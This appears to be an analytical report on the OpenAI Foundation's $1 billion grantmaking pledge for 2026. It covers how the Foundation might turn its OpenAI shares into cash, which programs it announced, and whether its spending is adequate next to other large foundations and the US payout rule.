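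### The possible routes to cash

The Foundation's most direct option is to sell shares to investors, either in a private deal or in a sale that the company organizes for several existing owners at once. The cash goes to the sellers, and the company issues no new shares. Taylor testified in May 2026 that the Foundation could now sell shares to finance its work. The agreement with California doesn't seem to prevent this. It requires the Foundation to give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a weakening of its Class N rights, but it has no clause about selling ordinary shares.

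Such a sale could still be awkward for the Foundation. The company sells new shares to many of the same investors who might buy the Foundation's existing ones, and in late 2026 it was struggling to find enough of them. The Foundation might want to sell just when the company wanted those buyers for itself, and Taylor chairs both boards. Investors might also wonder why an owner whose directors run the company was selling.

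A stock market listing would make the shares much easier to sell, because they would have a daily price and thousands of possible buyers. OpenAI's plans for one kept changing in 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). By mid-September OpenAI had ruled out 2026, according to *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that he expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). On 1 December EconoTimes reported that the listing was expected in the first half of 2027.

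That is probably too late for the pledge, which covers the year ending 24 March 2027. Existing shareholders also usually promise not to sell for a period after a listing, often about six months. If OpenAI listed in May 2027 on those terms, the Foundation couldn't sell shares on the market until about November, unless it sold some in the listing itself. A listing could help much more with the $25 billion commitment.

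The Foundation could also borrow against its shares. It would keep the shares and any growth in their value, but it would owe interest. A lender would probably advance only a fraction of the shares' value and might demand early repayment if their price fell. At an assumed interest rate of 6 percent, a $1 billion loan would cost $60 million a year, more than the Foundation gave away in 2025. Borrowing makes most sense as a short-term source of cash until OpenAI's shares are listed on a stock exchange.

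The Foundation could also get cash from the company, but dividends would be a clumsy way to provide it. The company would have to pay all its shareholders at the same rate, so to get $1 billion to an owner with 22.3 percent, it would have to pay out about $4.5 billion. OpenAI needs its money for computers. On the day of the recapitalization, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The company could instead donate cash directly to the Foundation, and all its shareholders would in effect bear the cost.

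Under the agreement with California, the company does have to give the Foundation reasonable services and resources without charge, including staff, research and access to its AI models. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the arrangement can't end without the Foundation's written consent. This could save the Foundation a good deal on software and administration, and let it offer OpenAI's models to scientists. But the agreement doesn't mention cash payments, and universities need cash to pay their researchers.

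Finally, the Foundation could give away shares instead of money. A large university or another foundation might accept them and hold them until OpenAI goes public, but a food bank or a small community group would find them nearly useless. The grantee, rather than the Foundation, would have to find a buyer, and would also bear the risk of a fall in price.

### Which route has paid for the pledge?

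The Foundation must have had some source of cash to pay its grants so far. A Foundation spokesperson said that its OpenAI shares would support the mission, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), but this does not show whether it had already sold any.

As far as public reporting shows, no one has disclosed where the money comes from. OpenAI hadn't listed its shares, so the Foundation can't have raised money yet by selling them on a public market. No private sale by the Foundation has come to light either, but that is only weak evidence that none took place, because the parties don't have to announce one. Taylor's testimony makes a sale the natural guess, but a loan or a gift from the company would fit the known facts equally well.

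According to its 2025 accounts, the Foundation started the year with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants. If it paid those grants in full by the end of the year, it must have received at least $27 million from elsewhere. So it could probably raise modest sums soon after the recapitalization, or even before it, but we can infer little from this about how it raised several hundred million dollars in 2026.

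The Foundation's tax return for 2026 should help show where the grant money came from, because US charities report donations and asset sales separately. The Foundation signed its 2024 return in November 2025, and its 2025 figures became public in December 2026. On that timetable, the 2026 figures would become public in late 2027, well after the pledge's deadline. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation has a dependable way to pay for grants or has relied on one-off help from the company.

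### Should the Foundation keep its shares?

The value of nearly everything the Foundation owns depends on OpenAI's share price. Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition that opposed the 2024 restructuring plan, has called on the Foundation to diversify, which would mean selling some of its OpenAI shares and buying other assets. This is ordinary advice for charities, meant to keep a bad year at one company from wiping out their grants.

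If an OpenAI model caused a serious accident, the company's share price would probably fall sharply. The Foundation would then have less money for AI resilience just when the need for it had become obvious.

The argument for keeping the shares is that selling early forgoes growth, and recent history supports it. Shares worth $25 billion in October 2025 were worth $36.5 billion by the following spring. If the Foundation had sold them in October, it would have missed a gain of $11.5 billion, more than eleven times the $1 billion pledge.

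Another, subtler reason to hold the shares is that they could act as a kind of insurance. If AI advances quickly and puts many people out of work, the need for grants to retrain them will grow, and so perhaps will the value of OpenAI. But this is a reason to own AI companies in general, and OpenAI could lose to its competitors even if AI as a whole does very well. Dina reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening.

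OpenAI's results in late 2026 show how easily the value of the stake could rise or fall. Annualized revenue, a recent month's sales projected over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes. But that figure had not grown in two months, and the quarter's performance was almost 20 percent below the company's projections. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times annualized revenue, so investors who pay it are betting on substantial future growth.

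Some investors had already become less willing to make that bet. EconoTimes reported that in September OpenAI had planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered both targets after demand fell short. The target valuation dropped by $150 billion, which reduces the hoped-for value of the Foundation's 22.3 percent stake by about $33 billion. Even the lower target is 47 percent above the spring valuation, so an investor who sold in the spring could still miss out on a gain.

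The past gains are therefore a poor guide to whether the Foundation should sell now. A price based on a valuation of $852 billion or $1.25 trillion already includes the growth that most investors expect. The Foundation would do better by holding only if OpenAI beat those expectations, and it has less reason than a venture capital fund to take that chance because its promises are in dollars.

Those promises also suggest how much stock the Foundation might sensibly sell. If OpenAI's share price fell by 90 percent from its spring level, the Foundation would still have about $19 billion in stock. If it could find buyers, it could pay for the $1 billion pledge many times over, but not the full $25 billion commitment. By selling about 13 percent of its shares at the spring price, it could have secured the whole commitment and kept the rest for growth. It would presumably have kept the share rights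 too, since OpenAI describes them without mentioning how many ordinary shares the Foundation has to hold.

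## Where has the money gone since the pledge?

Between April and October 2026, the Foundation announced roughly $765 million to $815 million for medical research, jobs, AI resilience and community groups. By December it had reportedly approved $1 billion in grants, though it had paid out much less. It has said little about where its cash comes from.

Those figures describe different stages. Announced money may be only a budget, with no recipients chosen yet. Committed money is a grant the Foundation has approved, and paid money has reached the recipient. A program with a $100 million budget may therefore have paid out nothing months after its launch.

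### The starting point in 2025

Nearly all of the roughly $41 million that the Foundation gave away in 2025 came from the first People-First AI Fund, which awarded $40.5 million to 208 US nonprofits that December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called this OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then. The recipients' work included technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. The grants averaged about $195,000, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that nonprofits could spend them however they liked.

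Nearly 3,000 organizations had applied to the People-First AI Fund, and about one in 14 received a grant. The Foundation awarded the remaining $9.5 million in spring 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Most of the recipients this time worked in health. Every Cure, for example, looks for new uses for old medicines. Its software scores about 3,000 approved drugs against about 18,500 diseases. Dollar For helps low-income patients apply to have their hospital bills forgiven. Outside health, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism received money to train local reporters to use AI.

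It isn't clear whether the $9.5 million counts toward the pledge, because the Foundation promised the money in 2025 but named the recipients after making the pledge. The amount is less than 1% of the $1 billion, so counting it would make little difference.

### Medical research

In April 2026 the Foundation launched AI for Alzheimer's with $100 million. Zaremba described this in *Resilience in the age of AI* as the Foundation's first $100 million of life sciences grants. The program is meant to pay for the work Taylor outlined in March, from tracing how the disease develops to matching treatments to patients. The Foundation was still recruiting a head for the program in late August, so it seems to have chosen the first grants before anyone was running the program full time.

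The second science program, Public Data for Health, followed on 15 September with more than $125 million for nonprofits and universities. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) gave two reasons for the program in *Public Data for Health*. The first is that AI can make discoveries in parts of mathematics without new data, but they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in medicine to need more observations of the world. The second is that a dataset that would be very valuable to everyone may not exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for it.

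One of the projects, OpenADMET, deals with a basic problem in drug design. A molecule that works against a disease in a laboratory dish may still be useless as a drug because the gut doesn't absorb it, the liver destroys it too quickly or it poisons the patient. Chemists would like to predict a molecule's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET) from its structure before spending years on it.

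OpenADMET plans to produce and publish high-quality measurements of these properties so that anyone can train an AI model on them. It will also run blinded competitions, in which researchers predict results they haven't seen and the organizers compare the predictions with the real measurements. This makes it hard to win with a model that has only memorized published data.

The approach has worked before. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a public archive called the Protein Data Bank and demonstrated its accuracy in a competition of this kind. But scientists had spent decades filling that archive, so OpenADMET is unlikely to repeat that success in a year or two. Mahajan and Trefethen make the possible gain sound rather large when they write that 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because ADMET properties are hard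 to predict. Many fail because they don't help patients, which better ADMET predictions would not fix.

Mahajan and Trefethen describe two other projects:

- CTD Commons wants to publish the files of failed drugs. A Common Technical Document (CTD) records a drug's development, including animal tests, manufacturing details and letters exchanged with US regulators. Most of this never appears in scientific papers, so other companies can repeat the same mistakes. The project will first have to find out whether the owners are willing to part with the files.
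- The University of North Carolina will collect data for personalized cancer vaccines. Designers of these vaccines now sequence a patient's tumor and use the result to predict which targets appear on the surface of its cells. The university will measure the targets directly in hundreds of tumors, along with how strongly the immune system reacts to them.

All three would produce something that drug companies could use but have little reason to fund themselves. The grants therefore probably aren't replacing money that would have come from elsewhere, which counts in the program's favor.

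Taylor's March note listed a third life sciences project, on deadly diseases that attract little funding. In early November, the ten most recent headlines on the OpenAI Foundation's news page, which go back to June, did not mention it. The project was to begin with a workshop, so it may be at an earlier stage than the other two.

### What happened to the jobs program?

The Foundation's largest announced sum for any program is for jobs and the economy. On 27 May 2026, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (Siddarth and Zaremba, 2026), the Foundation committed "an initial $250M" to grants, partnerships and direct work, which means it may spend some of the money on its own projects. The goal, "secure and abundant economic futures", is broad enough to cover almost anything from retraining to tax policy.

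The program then received little public mention. The OpenAI Foundation's home page did not list it among its priority programs, and none of the headlines from June to early November concerned a jobs project.

Zaremba offered a partial explanation in June, writing that the economic effects of AI belonged to the wider resilience agenda, but that the Foundation was developing this work as a separate program because the economic transition would be so large. So the program did not merge with AI resilience, at least not at first, and there is no sign that the Foundation canceled it. More likely, the Foundation announced the budget well before it knew what to spend it on. Until it names recipients, the $250 million is best treated as an intention.

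Semafor reported that OpenAI the company, not the Foundation, gave $1 million to 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience, along with up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Readers could confuse this much smaller program with the Foundation's because their aims are similar, but the money doesn't count toward the pledge.

### AI resilience and the share for model safety

Zaremba published his plan for AI resilience in early June and wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants in four areas. In an earlier interview, reported in Sources' *OpenAI’s quiet co-founder steps out*, he said he was using a memoir about the eradication of smallpox as a guidebook.

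In biosecurity, the Foundation would favor defenses that work against any germ, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, because nobody can know which germ an attacker might choose. In cybersecurity, it would help important organizations that can't afford the defenses large companies buy. Research on young people carried over from the March list.

The fourth area was AI model safety. Besides the independent testing Taylor had already promised, Zaremba wanted public infrastructure to check that companies deploy models safely, and more research on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

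He promised to name the recipients soon. Four months later, the home page's link to the latest AI resilience news still led to his June essay, and no list of grants had appeared among the headlines by early November. Some of the work had probably begun, since the OpenAI Foundation wrote in August that it was supporting efforts to detect new biological threats. It's odd, though, that the Foundation named 163 community groups in October but not the recipients of grants it had nearly finished arranging in June.

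As a result, nobody outside the Foundation can say how much has gone to model safety. If the Foundation divided the $130 million equally among the four areas, model safety would receive about $33 million, or 3 percent of the $1 billion. If all of it went to model safety, the share would be 13 percent. Later grants could raise either figure. Even $33 million might make a difference to independent testing groups, which are small compared with AI companies.

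Safety researchers also need computing power and access to the most capable models, which cash alone may not get them. In September the OpenAI Foundation advertised for someone to arrange both for the resilience program. The job included managing a partnership with the company covering model access, computing and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

Free access to OpenAI's models could be very useful to researchers, but it complicates the accounting. OpenAI already owes the Foundation this access under the agreement with California. If the Foundation passed some of it on to researchers and counted it toward the pledge at the normal price, it would get closer to $1 billion without spending anything. There is no evidence that it has done this. It could remove the doubt by reporting cash and donated services separately.

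### Civil society and local services

Makanju's program began on 13 August with a $100 million grant to the Common Health Coalition, a national alliance of health organizations. The grant, which Makanju announced in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, is meant to help more patients receive treatments that already exist.

The coalition will start with hepatitis C, a viral infection that damages the liver. A highly effective cure has been available for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. Many drop out between diagnosis and treatment. The coalition wants to use AI to search patients' records for these people, so that clinics with few staff know whom to contact first. It aims to double cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and later to do similar work on HIV prevention and some curable cancers.

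This is one of the few grants with a target that outsiders can check, although Makanju did not set a date for reaching it. It will be harder to tell whether AI caused any improvement. A well-funded campaign with more staff might raise cure rates without AI, so the coalition would need to compare its results with those of similar states or clinics that didn't have the tools.

The second People-First AI Fund is closer to what the Foundation did in 2025. It took applications from 15 June to 15 July, and on 1 October the Foundation named 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., that would share $50 million, according to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The average grant rose to about $307,000, over 50% more than in the first round, and most of the recipients were new to the fund.

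The fund favored community services, the arts and local journalism. JustFix in New York is exploring tools that help tenants understand their rent records and deal with eviction. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. The newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to help people search the Hawaii legislature's public records. Some of the money will go through organizations that support many small newsrooms, such as the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 of them.

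The most impressive results in the announcement come from the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, which used AI for paperwork and helped its partner schools double their Medicaid revenue and triple the number of students receiving mental health services. It did this before the October grant, so the results show that the Foundation can find promising groups but don't show that its new money has achieved anything yet.

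These grants are unrestricted too, and recipients can choose any company's AI tools or none. This partly answers the worry that Makanju's program might be a way to find customers for OpenAI. The Foundation also wants to give grantees technical help. Over the summer it advertised for an engineer to advise them on choosing or building AI tools, in a job listing titled *AI Deployment Engineer*. An adviser on the Foundation's payroll could still steer grantees toward OpenAI's products without meaning to.

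On 14 October the Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation, a large US charity, announced a $50 million partnership called Cities Deliver. It will support nonprofits that help city governments around the world use AI in public health, economic mobility, environmental resilience and civic engagement. Grants will range from $500,000 to $2 million, so the partnership could fund 25 to 100 of them if the whole sum goes to grants. The partners hope to reach up to 100 million people.

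Cities Deliver builds on projects that the Rockefeller Foundation had already supported, including a flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro and a tool that forecasts dengue outbreaks in Cali, Colombia. Applications closed on 29 November, so new grantees are unlikely to have received any money by early December. The $50 million is a joint total, so the OpenAI Foundation can fairly count only its own share toward the pledge.

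### Who runs the grantmaking?

The OpenAI Foundation probably still had no executive director in early November, more than seven months after the pledge. A charity would normally announce such an appointment, and the headlines on the Foundation's news page included new board members, among them the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but no executive director.

The program heads have therefore been presenting the Foundation's plans themselves. Trefethen signed the announcement on health data, Zaremba the ones on resilience and jobs, and Makanju the one on civil society. That can work for a while, but someone has to decide whether the next $100 million goes to Alzheimer's research or model safety, and the program heads can hardly be neutral. Without an executive director, that decision presumably falls to the board.

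The team was small as well. In August the OpenAI Foundation was looking for a head of talent and chiefs of staff for life sciences and AI resilience, among other roles. The staff shortage may help explain why the Foundation gave $100 million to a single health coalition, since one big grant takes far less work to administer than several hundred small ones.

### Adding up the announcements

| Announced in 2026 | Program | Amount | Stage at the time |
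|---|---|---|---|
| April | AI for Alzheimer's | $100 million | Grants announced |
| Spring | First People-First AI Fund, remainder | $9.5 million | Recipients named |
| May | Jobs and economic impact | $250 million | Budget |
| June | AI resilience | Over $130 million | Grants nearly final |
| August | Common Health Coalition | $100 million | Recipient named |
| September | Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | Grants announced, some recipients named |
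| October | Second People-First AI Fund | $50 million | Recipients named |
| October | Cities Deliver | Up to $50 million | Open to applications |
| **Total** | | **About $765 million to $815 million** | |

The lower total leaves out Cities Deliver, and the higher one assumes that the Foundation will pay for all of it. Both totals are otherwise minimums, because the table omits two September projects, one on AI forecasting for small farmers and one on AI that people use by voice, and because the resilience and health data figures are "more than" amounts.

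The public announcements come to roughly four-fifths of the $1 billion. Only about $385 million of that was for grants the Foundation had presented as settled. Another $380 million was for the jobs budget and the resilience grants, for which it had not published any recipients. The Foundation still had nearly six months left after the October announcements, so it was not behind schedule.

Health-related work accounts for at least $325 million if the hepatitis C project is included. The two life sciences programs and AI resilience total about $355 million, or 1.4 percent of the $25 billion commitment.

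### Where the $1 billion figure comes from

The claim that the Foundation has already approved $1 billion in grants comes from the New York Times story about the Foundation's 2025 tax filing. Two Chinese reports repeated it on 4 December, one by the technology site IT之家 (carried by 凤凰网) and one by the financial newspaper 科创板日报 (carried by Eastmoney). Both drew on the same reporting, so they don't confirm each other.

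The Foundation is the most likely source of the figure, which comes straight after a statement from a Foundation spokesperson in Eastmoney's version. The tax filing can't be the source, because it covers 2025 and the grants date from 2026. No outsider has been able to check the number against the Foundation's accounts.

Both reports date the approvals to "the past eight months". Counting back from early December, that period began in early April, just after the pledge, so the $1 billion doesn't seem to include older grants. Reading the phrase as the first eight months of 2026 would also conflict with the Foundation's own account. In late August it wrote only that it was "well on our way" to $1 billion, and its public announcements by then came to about $640 million.

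That leaves a gap of roughly $185 million to $235 million between the approvals and the announcements. Grants that the Foundation has not yet made public could account for it, as could the farming and voice projects. The gap would be wider if the Foundation hasn't yet turned the jobs budget into grants, because the announcements would then account for only about $515 million of the $1 billion. In that case, either the Foundation has approved nearly half a billion dollars that it has not told the public about, or it counts a program's budget as a commitment as soon as the board approves it, and the approved total includes money it has not yet granted.

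The reports don't give the exact amount paid or name the programs that received it. Even $200 million, about the least that "several hundred million" could mean, would be nearly five times what the Foundation gave away in 2025.

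## Is $1 billion a year enough for a charity this rich?

One billion dollars is about 0.8 percent of the $130 billion that the Foundation's shares were worth in October 2025, and 0.6 percent of the $167 billion that its shares and share rights were worth at the end of that year. Few large charities give away so little of what they own, though the sum is far more than the Foundation gave in 2025. It is reasonable for a first year but would be much too low as a permanent level.

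Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, called the OpenAI Foundation's early grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits" in an article that The Chronicle of Philanthropy published on 22 January 2026, two months before the pledge. He was talking about the $40.5 million awarded in December 2025, which was 0.03 percent of $130 billion. The pledge was about 25 times as large, so it would be unfair to quote him against it. For other critics, no sum would be enough. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told the same reporter that the Foundation was a glorified corporate responsibility program "whether they're spending $50 million or $50 billion".

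### The payout rule

The U.S. Code bases a private foundation's minimum yearly payout on 5 percent of the market value of its assets, excluding those it uses directly for its charitable work.

The IRS counts grants and reasonable administrative costs toward the minimum. Money set aside for a specific project can also count under certain conditions, but a gift to an organization that the foundation controls does not. A foundation has until the end of the following year to meet the minimum for any one year. It can use any excess to reduce its minimum over the next five years, and it owes a tax of 30 percent of any shortfall.

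For the OpenAI Foundation, 5 percent would be $6.5 billion at the October 2025 value and about $8.4 billion at the year-end value. The year-end figure would be about $7 billion without the share rights. If the Foundation owed $8.4 billion for 2026 and had paid only $1 billion of it by the end of 2027, the tax on the rest would be about $2.2 billion, more than twice the pledge.

As a public charity, the Foundation owes none of this. The exemption makes sense for a hospital or a food bank, which usually spends what it raises and has to keep persuading people to support it. It makes less sense for the Foundation, whose wealth comes from one company and which doesn't need to raise money. Not For Private Gain went through the Foundation's agreements with the attorneys general point by point in September 2026, and none of the commitments it lists sets a minimum level of giving.

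The 5 percent figure is only a legal minimum for one class of charity, and it doesn't establish how much the Foundation should spend. But US law does require it of other institutions with this kind of wealth.

### What other large funders spend

The Gates Foundation had about half as much money as the OpenAI Foundation at the end of 2025 and spent more than eight times the pledge that year. Its *Foundation Fact Sheet* gives an endowment of $89 billion and total charitable support of $8.47 billion. About $7.3 billion went to grantees and $1.17 billion to running costs, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Gates Foundation's budget for 2026 is $9 billion, and its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not expect the budget ever to go lower.

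The Gates Foundation can spend at this rate partly because its donors keep adding money and it plans to spend everything by 2045. It also has 2,215 employees, or about one for every $3.8 million it spends a year. At that ratio, the OpenAI Foundation would need roughly 260 people to spend $1 billion a year and 2,200 to spend $8.4 billion.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is more like the OpenAI Foundation because it also controls a large company, the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Its investment arm, Novo Holdings (2026), reported assets of €93 billion (about $107 billion) at the end of 2025. The foundation awarded 11.8 billion Danish kroner (roughly $1.8 billion) that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

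| Funder | Assets at end of 2025 | Yearly giving | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | $1 billion (the pledge) | 0.6 percent |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | $107 billion | $1.8 billion (2025) | 1.7 percent |
| Gates Foundation | $89 billion | $8.47 billion (2025) | 9.5 percent |

A foundation with a similar structure and a century of history gives at nearly three times the rate of the pledge, but at only a third of the US minimum. It gives so little because it pays for its grants out of dividends and investment returns. In 2025 the dividends from its companies came to 15 billion kroner, more than it awarded. OpenAI is losing money, so the OpenAI Foundation would have nothing to give if it followed the same practice.

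### The case for spending much faster

David Manheim (2026) argued in *$1 billion is not enough* that the Foundation should spend tens of billions of dollars a year. He published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the day after the pledge. Manheim does not endorse OpenAI's structure. He starts from what the company's leaders say they believe about AI and argues that the Foundation should spend soon in each of three possible futures.

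In one scenario, OpenAI keeps improving its models, makes large profits and grows much faster than 5 percent a year. The Foundation would then get richer even if it followed the payout rule, so Manheim thinks it would be irresponsible not to give away much of the gain.

His arithmetic is right. If the Foundation gave away 5 percent of its assets at the end of every year, it would grow as long as its shares rose by more than about 5.3 percent a year. In the last two months of 2025 its shares gained about $10 billion, more than a full year's minimum. But this only proves that the Foundation can afford to give more, and a dollar might do more good later, after it has grown.

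Michael Townsend made this objection in a reply to Manheim. He asked whether grantees would prefer $100 today or $10,000 in six years, and thought many would wait. Manheim answered that at that rate of growth, the Foundation could give away $20 billion a year and lose only about 13 percent of its eventual fortune, and that it would find $15 trillion even harder to spend well than $150 billion.

The 13 percent seems to be $20 billion divided by $150 billion, which covers only the first gift. Six yearly gifts would reduce the Foundation's eventual fortune by about 11 percent if it paid them at the end of each year, and 25 percent if it paid them at the start. The Foundation would give up $1.7 trillion to $3.7 trillion to make $120 billion of gifts, so waiting would be quite attractive if anyone could count on such growth. But nobody can count on a hundredfold rise from the spring 2026 valuation,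 which would make OpenAI worth about $85 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

Townsend's point still holds at more ordinary rates of return. At 20 percent a year, a dollar becomes about three dollars in six years. The Foundation should then wait if it expects to find uses in 2032 that are more than a third as good, per dollar, as the best uses today.

The benefits of a grant can grow too. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. The first class had five fellows, and MATS now trains several classes a year of around 100 people. Coefficient picked one of its best results, and most small grants don't turn out this well. But a funder that had invested its $250,000 for six years before giving it away would have missed those researchers'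 early work.

### If AI transforms the world, or OpenAI's shares crash

In Manheim's second future, OpenAI builds AI powerful enough to transform the world. The Foundation would be far richer, but he thinks its giving would hardly matter, because AI would already be ending poverty and curing cancer. OpenAI's leaders expect AGI soon. In an interview cited in Not For Private Gain, Altman said he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Manheim therefore thinks the Foundation should plan to spend everything within a decade.

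Tobias Häberli, another commenter, asked whether the rest of the board shared Altman's view and suspected that several directors did not. Manheim replied that directors with longer timelines should be stopping Altman from making ever larger bets on computing power. This challenge to the board is fair, but it doesn't settle how fast the charity should spend.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that charity would stop mattering, which assumes that AI's benefits would reach everyone without it. If AI made OpenAI's other shareholders enormously rich and left many other people behind, the Foundation's shares would be one of the few large fortunes already reserved for the public. Townsend had something like this in mind when he called them "humanity's endowment".

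Taylor's own point about having money ready before AGI arrives is a better reason to spend early. Manheim gives up this argument because he thinks the company should pay for alignment research and the Foundation should only insist that it does. If the company spends too little on safety, early grants from the Foundation could be worth far more than later ones.

In the third future, OpenAI falters or the AI boom turns out to be a bubble. Manheim says the Foundation should sell shares while the price is high. This is good advice, but the Foundation could follow it without making any grants, by putting the proceeds into government bonds.

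A fall in one company's share price can quickly shrink a foundation's wealth, as happened to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in 2025. Its assets fell from $163.8 billion to $107.3 billion that year, according to BioSpace, mainly because Novo Nordisk's share price dropped. It had started the year with almost exactly as much wealth as the OpenAI Foundation had at the end of it. The Danish foundation still increased its grants to a record level, because it had dividends coming in and about $35 billion in other investments. The OpenAI Foundation has no comparable dividends or other investments to draw on.

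### What would be left after five years?

An example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the Foundation starts with shares worth $190 billion, roughly their value at the spring 2026 price, and can sell as many as it needs. Suppose also that it makes grants at the end of each year and that the share price changes by the same percentage every year.

| Yearly change in share price | Spend $1 billion a year | Spend 5 percent a year | Spend $20 billion a year |
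|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 20 percent | $59 billion left, $5 billion given | $48 billion left, $24 billion given | Nothing left, $95 billion given |
| No change | $185 billion left, $5 billion given | $147 billion left, $43 billion given | $90 billion left, $100 billion given |
| Rises 20 percent | $465 billion left, $5 billion given | $366 billion left, $75 billion given | $324 billion left, $100 billion given |

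If OpenAI's shares rise, the 5 percent plan would give away $75 billion and the Foundation's wealth would still nearly double. Anyone who expects OpenAI to do well would have a hard time arguing that the plan will use up the endowment.

The $20 billion plan has a more noticeable cost. If the shares rise, the Foundation gives away $95 billion more than under the $1 billion plan and ends up with $141 billion less. Each extra dollar of grants therefore costs about $1.50 of later wealth, compared with about 65 cents if the shares fall. Giving early thus protects against a crash, much as diversifying would.

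The table counts every dollar of grants as equally useful, which overstates the benefit of the $20 billion plan. The Foundation would probably fund its best ideas first, so the last few billion dollars might achieve very little.

### Can anyone give away billions well?

Häberli agreed with Manheim that it would be bad if the Foundation were still giving less than 5 percent several years from now, but he didn't think it had to reach 5 percent in its first year. He pointed out that Coefficient Giving directed over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. He argued that a new foundation planning to give that much almost at once was not being "conservative". Manheim replied that this was the Foundation's second year, and that it could send money through established grantmakers while it built up its own staff.

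Coefficient Giving's slow growth is ambiguous evidence. Manheim thinks it gave slowly largely because its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, did not want to go faster. In a letter, Coefficient's chief executive reported that total giving rose by more than 50 percent in 2025 and that spending on technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million. But the chief executive also described grantmakers' time as scarce, and warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because some teams would be helping to start organizations that could absorb more money later.

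A LessWrong commenter on *$1 billion is not enough* was much more pessimistic, and thought it close to impossible to give away $10 billion productively. Data on what works is sparse and often doesn't apply elsewhere. Few people can interpret it well, and a funder who lacks this skill can't easily tell whether the people it hires have it. Billions of dollars also attract fraud and mediocre projects, which the commenter thought was a particular danger in AI safety.

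Manheim accepted that the data was poor and that some money would be wasted, but answered that the Foundation could hire people with track records, as it had with Trefethen, and that global health was a much safer field for large grants than AI safety. He also thought it was worth tolerating more fraud to move faster, because keeping fraud to 0.1 percent costs far more than keeping it below 10 percent. He seems right about fraud, but the bigger risk is honest work that achieves little, which auditors can't catch.

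Manheim's main example of where the money could go is GiveWell, which looks for charities that save the most lives per dollar. He suggested that with ten times as much money, GiveWell could accept programs that cost $6,000 per life saved, up from about $5,000, and would instantly have many more to fund. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) allows a rough check of this claim. GiveWell lowered its standard that year from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which lets it pay up to a third more for the same amount of good. It estimated that this might add about $90 million of grants in 2026.

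That is far less than tens of billions. GiveWell also said that near-term needs far exceeded the money it expected to raise, so good projects haven't necessarily run out. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, after doubling its research staff in two years. It could probably use a large gift from the Foundation, but not $10 billion next year. Spending most of the Foundation's money on malaria nets would also fit poorly with its mission, which is about AGI.

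The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has shown that a donor can give away far more than $1 billion in a year. She gave more than $7.1 billion in 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *MacKenzie Scott's Boldest Year Yet* (2026). Most of her gifts that year went to organizations she had already supported, which makes it easier to give large amounts. It takes years to find out how much good such gifts did.

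The Foundation could also create organizations to fund. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* compares this to a venture studio, a firm that develops business ideas and recruits founders to carry them out. It notes that one such firm, Sutter Hill, invested $3.1 billion in 2021. The comparison is a little generous, because successful companies can raise money from other investors and earn it from customers, while many charities would still depend on the Foundation. Pathways AI itself expects a shortage of talented people at every stage.

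When pressed on LessWrong, Manheim said the Foundation could certainly give away $2 billion to $3 billion fairly well by meeting the full funding requests of GiveWell and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. That is more believable for the near future than tens of billions, and still two to three times the pledge.

### A public target

Häberli proposed that the Foundation publish ambitious targets for increasing its giving, perhaps reaching 5 percent of its assets by 2028. Manheim called that date far too conservative for people who expect AGI so soon. But he agreed that ambitious public commitments could be enough, and wrote that he would admit the Foundation was doing its job if it spent the $25 billion within two years.

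Häberli's target is harder to reach than Manheim suggests. If the stake stayed at $190 billion, 5 percent would be $9.5 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's budget. To get there from $1 billion in 2026, the Foundation would have to triple its giving in 2027 and again in 2028. Coefficient tripled its giving in one year, but only in one field and starting from $46 million. US foundations gave $117 billion in 2025, according to Fortune, so $9.5 billion would add about 8 percent to the total.

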